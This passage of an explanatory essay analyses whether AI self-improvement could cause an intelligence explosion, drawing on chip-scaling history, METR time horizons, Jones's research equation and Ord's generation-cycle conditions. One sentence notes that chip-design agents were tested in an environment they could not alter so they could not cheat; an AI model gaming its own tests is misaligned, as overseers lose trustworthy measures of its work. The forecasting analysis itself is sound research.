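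The change affects the argument for runaway growth because Yudkowsky's series of halving intervals depends on researchers thinking faster on each new chip. A chip with twice as many cores can run twice as many AI researchers, as in Solomonoff's model, but doesn't automatically make any of them faster. In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky avoided this problem by assuming that the researchers were simulated human brains. Because a brain does many things at once, spreading the simulation over more cores could speed it up until every part that could run in parallel was doing so.

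Growth in density has slowed as well. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reports in *Yarı iletkenlerde yeni yol haritası* that the density of logic circuits rose by about 50% a year between 1998 and 2010 and much more slowly after that. The site's *TSMC, 2029'a kadarki yol haritasını açıkladı* (2026) says TSMC expected its N2 process to reach its first products in 2026. The A14 process, planned for 2028, fits 23% more logic into the same area, and A13 adds another 6% in 2029. At that pace, density takes about eight years to double.

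TSMC has also put off buying the newest and most expensive lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. One of its executives said the company could still get enough improvement from its existing machines. DonanımHaber suggests that cost matters too, because TSMC is already spending heavily on new factories while demand for AI chips is growing quickly. If so, the AI boom is currently funding additional chips more than denser ones. A larger gain may come from stacking transistors, but the Belgian research institute imec doesn't expect the first process of that kind until 2034.

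### What AI adds to chip design

AI has begun to do some of the design work. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, asked AI agents to improve BOOM, an open-source processor core that research teams had developed for more than a decade. The agents studied where the processor lost time, proposed changes, wrote them into the design and fixed the resulting bugs. Other software tested each version in an environment the agents couldn't alter, so they couldn't cheat.

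In less than a month, with no human involvement, the agents made the BOOM core 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of programs. The new design completed 85% more instructions per clock cycle and ran at a 27% higher frequency, but took up 33% more area. Chips used to take more than two years to improve that much, but the comparison with Moore's Law is limited because some of the gain was catching up. BOOM started well behind commercial processors, and the agents had a review of industry designs to learn from. The researchers also spent many months developing the system before that final run, and they measured the gains in simulation, without manufacturing a chip.

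Commercial tools show a similar pattern of large gains in some parts of the work. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) lists claims about design software, nearly all of which come from the companies that sell it or their customers. Synopsys reports that its agents can produce tested design code up to 50 times faster than its own tools without agents. It earlier reported a twofold speed-up, or fivefold in select cases, for the whole path from a written specification to tested code, which takes a team four to six months. Fujitsu reported that its engineers were 10% to 30% more productive at writing design code.

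Amdahl's law would predict the gap between these figures. If testing took half a project's time and became 50 times faster, the whole project would finish less than twice as fast. The later stages, which turn the code into a physical layout, are especially hard to speed up because some tools take days or weeks to run. Synopsys also expects people to keep making the crucial approval decisions.

Chip-design tools are still improving quickly. Synopsys planned to release seven design agents by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). It is also working with OpenAI on a model that operates chip-design software (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*). But better design doesn't make transistors smaller. When Moore broke down the sources of progress in 1975, clever design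 was the one he expected to run out, while finer lines depended on manufacturing. AI could restart Moore's Law only if it also sped up research on materials, machines and factories.

### What Moore's Law can tell us about AI

People used better chips to help make better chips, but this feedback was too weak to overcome the growing difficulty of the work, and growth stayed exponential only because research effort kept rising. If AI remains one more tool for human researchers, its progress might likewise be steady while budgets grow quickly and slow down when they no longer do.

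The usual reply, as with Felten's objection, is that people were still doing the research, so the human part of the loop never sped up. In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky illustrates the difference by imagining that chips from six doublings in the future suddenly arrive. Engineers using them would work slightly faster, while engineers running on them as software would work 64 times as fast. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes the same closed loop for AI, in which AI systems do the chip research and the resulting chips supply more and better AI labour. The chip industry has never worked this way, so we can't infer from the steadiness of Moore's Law whether a closed loop would be steady too.

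Yudkowsky put a version of this to Kurzweil, who suggested on the spot that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as AI became better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect this, and thought it would be a strange coincidence if chip design suddenly became much harder just as AI took it over. Hanson was more reluctant to reason from "difficulty", which nobody can observe directly, and preferred to rely on measured trends.

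Bloom and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of that difficulty. Between 1971 and 2014 there were about 21 doublings, and the research needed for each one rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore needed about 14% more research than the one before. At that rate, Yudkowsky's series would still reach infinity, in 4.7 years instead of 4. The research needed would have to double each time to stop the series from reaching infinity in a finite time.

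Other ways of counting don't change this result much. The increase is about 31% per doubling if we use Intel's research alone, and 20% if we use Burg and Ausubel's slower doubling time. Adding back the help that engineers got from computers would raise it too, but only to 27% per doubling even if engineers without that help would have needed ten times as much effort by 2014. The historical fall in research productivity is enough to explain why human engineers couldn't speed up Moore's Law, but it is much too small to prevent a speedup if researchers double in speed every time chips do.

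This calculation favors the closed loop in several ways. Like the original series, it treats all research as thinking, although some of the spending paid for equipment and experiments. It assumes that denser chips make AI researchers proportionally faster, which has been harder to achieve since Dennard scaling ended. It also uses an average that stops in 2014. If density now takes eight years to double, each doubling needs four times as much research as it did under the two-year law, or more if research budgets have grown. If that fourfold increase came over four doublings, each needed about 40% more research than the last, and the loop would still run away. If it came over two, each needed twice as much as the last, and even AI researchers running on the new chips would only just keep up.

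## Does intelligence rise as fast as computing power?

The answer depends on how we measure intelligence, which has no agreed unit. Moore's Law avoids this problem because engineers can count components and say that one chip has exactly twice as many as another. Most tests of ability only rank the test-takers. If three AI systems score 40, 60 and 80 on an exam, the third is probably the best and the first the worst. But the questions that only the third system can answer may be much harder than the rest, so the two 20-point gaps may not represent equal differences in ability.

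The shape of a growth curve depends on the size of the steps on the scale. Suppose a company releases a better system every year. If we rate the systems 1, 2, 3 and 4, growth is linear. If we rate them 1, 2, 4 and 8, it is exponential. If we rate them 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75 out of 100, it is levelling off. All three scales put the systems in the same order. Percentage growth also needs a meaningful zero. A rise from 10°C to 20°C doubles the number, but in Fahrenheit the same change is from 50° to 68°, a rise of 36%.

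### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts that self-improving systems would then keep accelerating until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers that claim extraordinary and thinks it needs unusually strong evidence.

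Thorstad expects AI researchers to face declining productivity like that seen in drug research. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. He expects a similar decline in AI because the difficulty lies in the problem, not the researcher. He also expects bottlenecks of the kind that Amdahl's law describes, and physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These are good reasons to expect growth to slow eventually, but they don't establish when. Research productivity in chips, for example, fell too gradually to stop, on its own, a loop in which researchers speed up along with their computers.

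Thorstad also finds the arguments for Chalmers's proportionality thesis weak. Chalmers supported it with the example of Alan Turing. In Chalmers's view, Turing was only fairly slightly more intelligent than an average person, but he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the example doesn't separate intelligence from skill at design, because some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

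Bostrom's argument is more detailed. He calculates AI's rate of improvement by dividing the design effort going into it by the effort that each unit of improvement requires, and gives reasons to expect the first to be high and the second low. One of his scenarios begins with a computer simulation of a human brain, which programmers could quickly simplify and speed up. Thorstad finds this plausible, but he sees no reason to expect such quick gains to last long enough to produce a superintelligence.

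Thorstad's argument about computing power bears most directly on Moore's Law. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad also notes that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those 50 years. He thinks many readers will find this implausible, and he invites anyone who disagrees to name a measure of intelligence that has consistently grown exponentially.

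### One chess record on three scales

Chess provides such a measure, at least formally. Ord points out that an Elo rating, the standard score for chess players, is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. The rating system turns these ratios into differences:

difference in Elo = 400 × log₁₀(odds of winning)

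Ignoring draws, a lead of 120 points gives odds of about 2 to 1, a lead of 400 gives 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 gives 100 to 1. Adding points therefore multiplies the odds. The table follows an imaginary chess program that gains 60 points a year and plays against its original version.

| Year | Elo points gained | Strength relative to the original | Games won against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
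| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 240 | 4 | 80% |
| 8 | 480 | 16 | 94% |
| 12 | 720 | 63 | 98.4% |
| 16 | 960 | 251 | 99.6% |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The program's rating rises linearly, its strength doubles every two years as under Moore's Law, and its share of wins levels off just below 100%. Ord concludes that we could describe the real history of computer chess as either linear or exponential. The same reply applies to Felten's suspicion that machine design might resemble chess.

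This weakens Thorstad's argument but doesn't show that he is wrong about an explosion. Anyone can turn a linear series into an exponential one by changing the scale, so an exponential scale is no evidence of explosive growth. We need an independent reason to prefer one scale. In a debate about recursive self-improvement, the most relevant scale is how quickly a system can do AI research, because that speed feeds back into further progress. A chess program that beats its predecessor 1,000 times out of 1,001 may be no better at designing chess programs, so neither its rating nor its strength is the right measure.

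The choice of scale also affects a later step in Thorstad's argument. He writes that if intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing power, exponential growth in intelligence would require super-exponential growth in computing. This is true if each doubling of computing power adds a fixed amount of intelligence, but not if it multiplies intelligence by a fixed factor, even a small one. Suppose intelligence is proportional to the square root of computing power. If computing power doubles every two years, intelligence then doubles every four years, which is slower but still exponential. If a chess program gained 60 Elo points from each doubling of computing power, its strength would follow this square-root rule, while its rating would rise only linearly over time.

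### What the time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is measured in a more familiar unit, human working time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and records how long successful attempts take. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures difficulty, not how long a system can work alone. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. The 50% is also an average over very uneven results. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third and had mixed results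 on the rest.

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they saw signs that the doubling time had fallen to about four months in 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research needs were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon grows 3.3-fold each year, and with a four-month doubling time, it grows eightfold. Under Moore's Law, the number of components grows only 1.4-fold a year.

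These numbers do not directly measure ability. Understanding AI notes that GPT-2 could do tasks that took people about two seconds and GPT-5 could do tasks that took about three hours, and calls the longer tasks 5,400 times "harder". They take people 5,400 times as long, but they may require a different kind of skill or merely fewer mistakes.

The measurements are also rough. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The longest tasks are a particular problem because having people do them is expensive. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and had estimated the others (METR, 2026). If the estimates for long tasks are too high, the horizon will appear to grow faster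 than it does.

Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. The best models' scores rose in roughly a straight line, by about 0.55 points a year. These scores also predict METR's time horizons fairly well, but the relationship is exponential, so a gain of 0.55 points corresponds to a horizon 7.6 times as long. The capability score resembles an Elo rating because Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark, expressed as odds, depends exponentially on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, just as the odds of winning at chess depend on the gap between two players' ratings.

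A sudden change of pace is easier to detect, whichever scale is used. If progress doubled in speed overnight, a capability score and its logarithm would both start to rise twice as fast at that moment. Epoch AI finds that its capability index sped up by 90% in April 2024 and METR's time horizon by 40% that October, so both measures show a break, but of different sizes. Breaks are still hard to detect reliably. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which nothing had sped up, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

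### Real work and matters of judgement

Different tasks can also give very different time horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit the kind of curve METR uses to these figures, the agents' 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours. It doubled every five months, but the October figure is less than half METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work depends on knowledge of what came before.

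If we instead require the agents to succeed 80% of the time, the same curves imply that their horizon grew by only about 30% in those seven months. The growth is smaller because the agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. This calculation is rough, since it extends each curve well beyond the two points that define it, but it agrees with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which the writer Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. On METR's own tasks, however, the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends.

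The time horizon also leaves out work that no program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such judgement matters in AI research because researchers must choose what to study before anyone can check the result.

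### How a time horizon could become infinite

Taking a logarithm can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but if a quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord therefore argues that whether growth will reach infinity depends much less on the choice of scale than whether it is exponential. There is an exception when one of the scales has a maximum, and he thinks METR's time horizon is close to such a case.

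If an AI system has a 5% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work, it will complete a task that takes a human about 14 hours half the time. Now suppose that engineers reduce that chance by one percentage point every year.

| Year | Chance of a fatal mistake per hour | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14 hours |
| 1 | 4% | 17 hours |
| 2 | 3% | 23 hours |
| 3 | 2% | 34 hours |
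| 4 | 1% | 69 hours |
| 5 | 0% | infinite |

The time horizon grows super-exponentially and reaches infinity in year 5, but only because the system has stopped making mistakes on this kind of task. Ord compares this to the infinity that appeared at the edge of a black hole in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations. Physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates and not from anything physical. Similarly, an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like METR's, which are mostly routine computer work. The system might still be unable to learn on the job or from a few examples, and another system might do much harder tasks with far less computation.

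Ord adds that a longer time horizon need not speed up the feedback loop. The horizon measures the length of tasks a system can handle, while the loop's speed depends partly on generation time, the time one cycle of improvement takes. A system could become able to handle year-long projects without shortening the time needed to train its successor.

### Chips, spending and algorithms

We can measure one aspect of AI progress, the efficiency of training methods, without a unit of intelligence. We choose a level of performance and compare how much compute it took to train different models to that level. This only requires knowing that two models are equally good, not how much better one is than another. If the newer model needed half the compute, its developers' methods were twice as efficient.

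Ho and colleagues use this idea to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Their equation is

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability score, *F* is the compute used to train it, and *b* represents the quality of the methods. To find *k*, which measures how much extra compute helps, they compared small and large models from the same family, since these share the same algorithms and data. Three generations of the Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168. They then found that *b* had risen by about 0.30 points a year among the best models, which means that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

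More compute must account for most of the remaining 0.25 points, which with the same *k* corresponds to about 4.5 times as much training compute each year. Ho and colleagues don't divide this between better chips and higher spending. For a rough division, we can assume that computation per dollar doubles every two years, in line with Moore's Law.

| Source of progress | Yearly gain, as a multiple of compute | Points of capability per year |
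|---|---|---|
| Better chips (assumed) | 1.4× | 0.06 |
| More spending | 3.2× | 0.19 |
| Better algorithms and data | 6× | 0.30 |
| All three | about 26× | 0.55 |

On these figures, chips account for only about a tenth of the progress. GPT-5, which OpenAI released about two and a half years after the original GPT-4, scores 1.05 points higher. With Moore's Law alone, the same gain would have taken about 18 years.

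The figure for algorithms is very uncertain. The first two Llama generations imply that the compute needed falls four- or fivefold a year, while the third implies twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues don't know why it differs. Their full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold. At a fixed level of compute, better algorithms might add 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, so they could account for anywhere from a fifth of all progress to nearly all of it. The figure also includes everything other than training compute, such as better data. The equation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

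Progress can also speed up without any change in the growth of compute. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain Anthropic's recent speed-up.

Moore's Law is therefore a poor model for AI progress as a whole. Slower progress in chips would remove only a small part of the yearly gain. Growth in spending contributes more, but it can't continue at this rate for long, because a budget that rises 3.2-fold a year is about a hundred times larger after four years. If spending on training stopped growing and the other two sources continued as before, capability would rise by about 0.36 points a year instead of 0.55. Under the relationship that Ho and colleagues found, the time horizon would then double about every six months instead of every four.

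That estimate may be too optimistic, because the sources of progress depend on one another. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so if budgets stopped growing, algorithmic progress might slow too. The steady improvement in algorithms might then resemble the doubling of components on chips, which continued only because companies kept increasing their research effort.

The importance of algorithms also suggests looking for recursion in software more than in chips. Ord notes that several recent models of recursive self-improvement track the efficiency of AI software and so avoid the problem of measuring intelligence. He would call what they describe an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, since it produces more AI researchers but not necessarily more intelligent ones. He considers it something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors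 more intelligent. But he doubts that unlimited efficiency would be enough for human-level performance in every field, because performance might level off on tasks whose answers no program can check.

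## When does a self-improving process speed up, hold steady or fade?

In both Yudkowsky's series and Moravec's equations, progress speeds up only if research effort rises faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Economists have a standard equation for this relationship, and most recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it.

### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain why economies grow. If *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of researchers, then

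d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which technology improves, and δ is a constant for how productive researchers are in general. The exponent λ determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. With λ at ¾, the value that Bloom and colleagues tried for chips, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.7 times as fast.

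The exponent β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see if we divide both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ*L*^λ ÷ *A*^β

If β is ½ and the number of researchers is fixed, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate by 29%. Growth keeps slowing, but technology never stops improving. For growth to stay steady, *L*^λ has to rise as fast as *A*^β, which is why chip companies needed 18 times the research effort to keep Moore's Law going. According to Ord, Jones gave a similar explanation for steady economic growth, in which better technology supported a larger population, which supplied more researchers.

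### When AI supplies the researchers

In the AI version of the model, *A* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research AI systems can do with a given amount of compute. AI labour is again compute multiplied by efficiency, or *L* = *CA*, so doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) count a gain in ability as a doubling of efficiency if it helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would.

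Replacing *L* with *CA* gives

growth rate = δ*C*^λ *A*^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, only *A* changes. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because the workforce is larger and divides it by 2^β because the problems are harder, for a net factor of 2^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. In Jones's original form, *A* improves at a speed proportional to *A*^(1+λ−β), so growth accelerates only if that exponent exceeds 1, which is Moravec's threshold again.

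The table compares three processes whose first doubling takes a year.

| | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| 5th doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 20.9 months |
| 10th doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 3.5 years |
| 20th doubling | 26 days | 12 months | 14 years |
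| All 20 doublings | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |

When λ − β is 0.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 years. When λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. The process still improves a thousandfold in its first 20 years, but the next thousandfold improvement takes another 81 years.

### Returns to research

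Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research, or *r*. It exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain *r* by asking what happens to a technology when its research inputs double. If the technology also doubles, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples, *r* is 2. The inputs are cumulative, so they include all the research ever done in the field.

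The ratio is useful because we can estimate it while people are still doing the research. When growth is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For chips, 35% a year divided by just under 7% gives about 5. If researchers don't duplicate work, each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, or about 14% more for chips, the same figure as before.

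Notation differs between papers, but the three versions here put the border between speeding up and fading in the same place. Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. His *r* also has its threshold at 1, but away from that threshold its values differ from those of the usual *r*. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the usual *r* is 1.5 and Ord's is 1.2. Whitfill and Wu (2025) write φ for 1−β in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, so their condition for an explosion is φ + λ > 1.

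The usual *r* shows whether growth will accelerate, but not how sharply. If *r* is 3 and researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1), each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. If *r* is still 3 but duplication lowers λ to ½, each doubling takes 79% as long. For a given *r*, duplication therefore makes both an explosion and a fade more gradual.

### A fading process can still be fast

The returns to research also don't indicate how fast the process will be when it begins. Eth and Davidson expect progress to jump as soon as AI can do all the research, because training an AI system takes far more compute than running one. They estimated in 2025 that a company with enough compute to train a leading model could then use that compute to run hundreds of thousands of copies of the model.

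They illustrate the result with a first doubling that takes a month. If *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The process is fading, but the software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. If *r* is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. Either process would bring very rapid change in its first year, and only as the doublings went on would it become clear whether the process was fading or speeding up.

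Steady exponential growth looks unlikely in this model because it requires *r* to be exactly 1. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might still hold *r* at that value. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments imposed restrictions when infections rose and lifted them when infections fell, and for long periods in many countries, each infected person passed the virus to about one other. Governments might likewise restrict AI research when progress seemed too fast and lift the restrictions when it seemed too slow.

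Jones's equation also has no ceiling, so with constant exponents even a fading process eventually passes every finite level. That can't be right for a fixed set of computers, which can run only a finite number of programs. Eth and Davidson accept that *r* must fall to zero as software approaches its physical limits, so an explosion would end when *r* dropped below 1, but they doubt that the limits are close. By their estimate, a human brain does about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI models of early 2025 used nearly 100 times as many in training. If a brain can learn that much from so little computation, there should be considerable room to make AI training more efficient.

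This argument shows only that better learning methods are possible in principle, not that AI systems could find them by improving today's methods step by step. Ord lists several lower ceilings that an explosion might reach first, including the limits of neural networks, a lack of training data in some fields and weaknesses in the AI system that starts the process.

### Improvement comes in cycles

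The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if AI researchers benefited from every discovery as soon as they made it. In practice, a company has to finish building a new model before that model can help with the next one. In August 2026, Ord showed that this delay changes the conditions for infinite growth.

He compares the process to the squeal of a microphone near a loudspeaker. The speaker amplifies the sound, the microphone picks it up, and the speaker amplifies it again. With the microphone 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps of that length. We can usually ignore such short steps, but a step in AI development may take months.

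Suppose that each generation of AI takes six months to build its successor, and that the gains grow with each cycle. The first cycle doubles the level of technology, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256.

| Cycle | Generation time | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 2× | 6 months |
| 2nd | 6 months | 4× | 3 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 16× | 6 weeks |
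| 4th | 6 months | 256× | 3 weeks |

The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but the technology's level stays finite at every date because only a finite number of cycles have occurred, each with a finite gain. Growth is super-exponential for as long as the pattern lasts. It could become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time also shrank towards zero.

The cycles also have to shrink fast enough. Ord's "Zeno condition" is that the lengths of all the cycles must add up to a finite total. It is named after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. If each cycle takes half as long as the last, the total is twice the length of the first cycle, as in Yudkowsky's series. But if the cycles take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on, they become as short as you like, yet their total grows without limit.

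The gains must also meet a "boundlessness condition", which requires their sum to exceed every finite amount. This is easy to meet, since gains of 1 unit in the first cycle, ½ in the second, ⅓ in the third and so on are enough. Ord proves that growth becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if both conditions hold, so even very large gains can't make up for cycles that shrink too slowly.

He illustrates this with two extreme cases. In one, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. In the other, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n*. Only the second process ever reaches infinity, but it takes about 100 years to do so and has gained only about 69 units after 50 years. If *A* starts at 1, the first process passes a number with 600 digits in just over two years. Whether growth reaches infinity is therefore a poor guide to how much it would change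 the world within a lifetime.

### What happens when cycles can't get shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could approach zero. AI development contains many feedback loops of very different lengths. Replacing the current technology for printing chips might take decades, while developing a better training process takes months. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, in seconds. But the fast loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to stop producing gains unless the slower loops also continue.

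Eth and Davidson are more hopeful about shortening the training of new models, which they consider one of the two main obstacles to an explosion in software. More efficient training methods let a company train the same model in less time, so each generation could take less time than the last. If training becomes four times as efficient, a company can finish a three-month training run in about three weeks or spend the full three months on a more capable model, but it can't get the full benefit of both. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually.

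Suppose we add such a minimum to the accelerating process in the earlier table, so that each cycle still doubles the technology but none can take less than three months. The doublings speed up as before until the 11th, which takes exactly three months and ends about six years after the start. From then on, growth is exponential at four times the initial rate, with the technology doubling every three months, or growing 16-fold a year. At 7.7 years, when the original equation reaches infinity, the technology is about 200,000 times its starting level.

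Ord describes a similar course in phases. Technology first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth settles into a much faster exponential if each cycle still brings the same percentage gain, or becomes linear if each cycle adds a fixed amount. Finally, the technology approaches a ceiling and levels off, so the whole history is an S-curve with a super-exponential stretch in the middle.

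### Why early results can't settle the question

Ord warns that measuring a company's returns to research over any finite period cannot establish whether an explosion has begun without strong assumptions about what comes later. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on how progress relates to capability at every future level. High returns today may collapse at the next level, and slow progress may later speed up.

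A rising growth rate doesn't prove that growth is hyperbolic either. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, it would follow roughly e^(0.05*t*²). That is faster than any exponential but, unlike a hyperbola, never reaches infinity. Many people would conclude from the first three months that the measure was on a hyperbola.

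Even if Jones's equation held exactly, the evidence might be too noisy to show whether a process will speed up or fade. Suppose two processes have no duplicated work and each takes one year to double the first time, but *r* is 1.05 for one and 0.95 for the other. Under the equation, the first would reach infinity after about 31 years, while the second would keep slowing down for ever. But the first would complete five doublings in 4.7 years and the second in 5.4 years, so a modest error in measuring either process would hide the difference.

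Ord still treats returns above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion and returns below it as some evidence against. He also recommends tracking how the returns are changing and how quickly and how far generation times can fall. He suggests governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

### When thinking can't replace experiments

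The AI version of Jones's equation assumes that more researchers can always do more research. But AI research also needs compute for experiments, and a fixed set of computers can run only so many. How much this limits research depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, they can't replace each other at all. Below 1, a shortage of one eventually limits output, however much there is of the other. Above 1, output can grow without limit even if only one of them grows.

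The table shows how a laboratory's research output changes when it gains many more AI researchers but no more compute for experiments. It uses the production formula in Whitfill and Wu's model and assumes that researchers and experiments are equally important at the start. The laboratory's original output is set to 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10× the researchers | Output with 10,000× the researchers |
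|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 100 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 2,550 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a laboratory still makes a useful gain with ten times as many researchers, but having 10,000 times as many adds hardly anything more because the researchers are waiting for experiments. A feedback loop could therefore seem to work well at first and then stall.

Whitfill and Wu work out what this means for an explosion with fixed compute. If the elasticity is above 1, the usual condition applies, and *r* has to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, *r* has to be higher, because extra researchers contribute only part of the gain. In the laboratory above, it would have to exceed 2. If the elasticity is below 1, growth can explode only if β is negative, so that each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could already have produced an explosion,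 which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

People disagree about whether better software relieves the shortage of compute. Eth and Davidson argue that it does, because more efficient training reduces the compute each experiment needs. If anyone could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Whitfill and Wu consider the possibility that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current models. In that case, a company that uses as much compute for research as for training its main model can run one full-scale experiment. Better algorithms don't change that number, because they make the experiment more productive but also improve the models it has to match.

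The disagreement is about how well small experiments predict large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. If researchers can always learn what they need at a thousandth of full scale, they can run a thousand experiments on the budget for one full-scale experiment. But that advantage is fixed, so it only postpones the shortage. To end the shortage, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones, or at doing without experiments.

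Eth and Davidson think AI researchers might get more out of each experiment. They could find errors before running it, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and compare that result with every earlier one. They could also concentrate on scaffolds and other improvements that need little compute. These changes could plausibly make each experiment several times more valuable, but it is less clear why the value should keep doubling each time the number of researchers does. Attempts to measure the elasticity have so far given conflicting answers.

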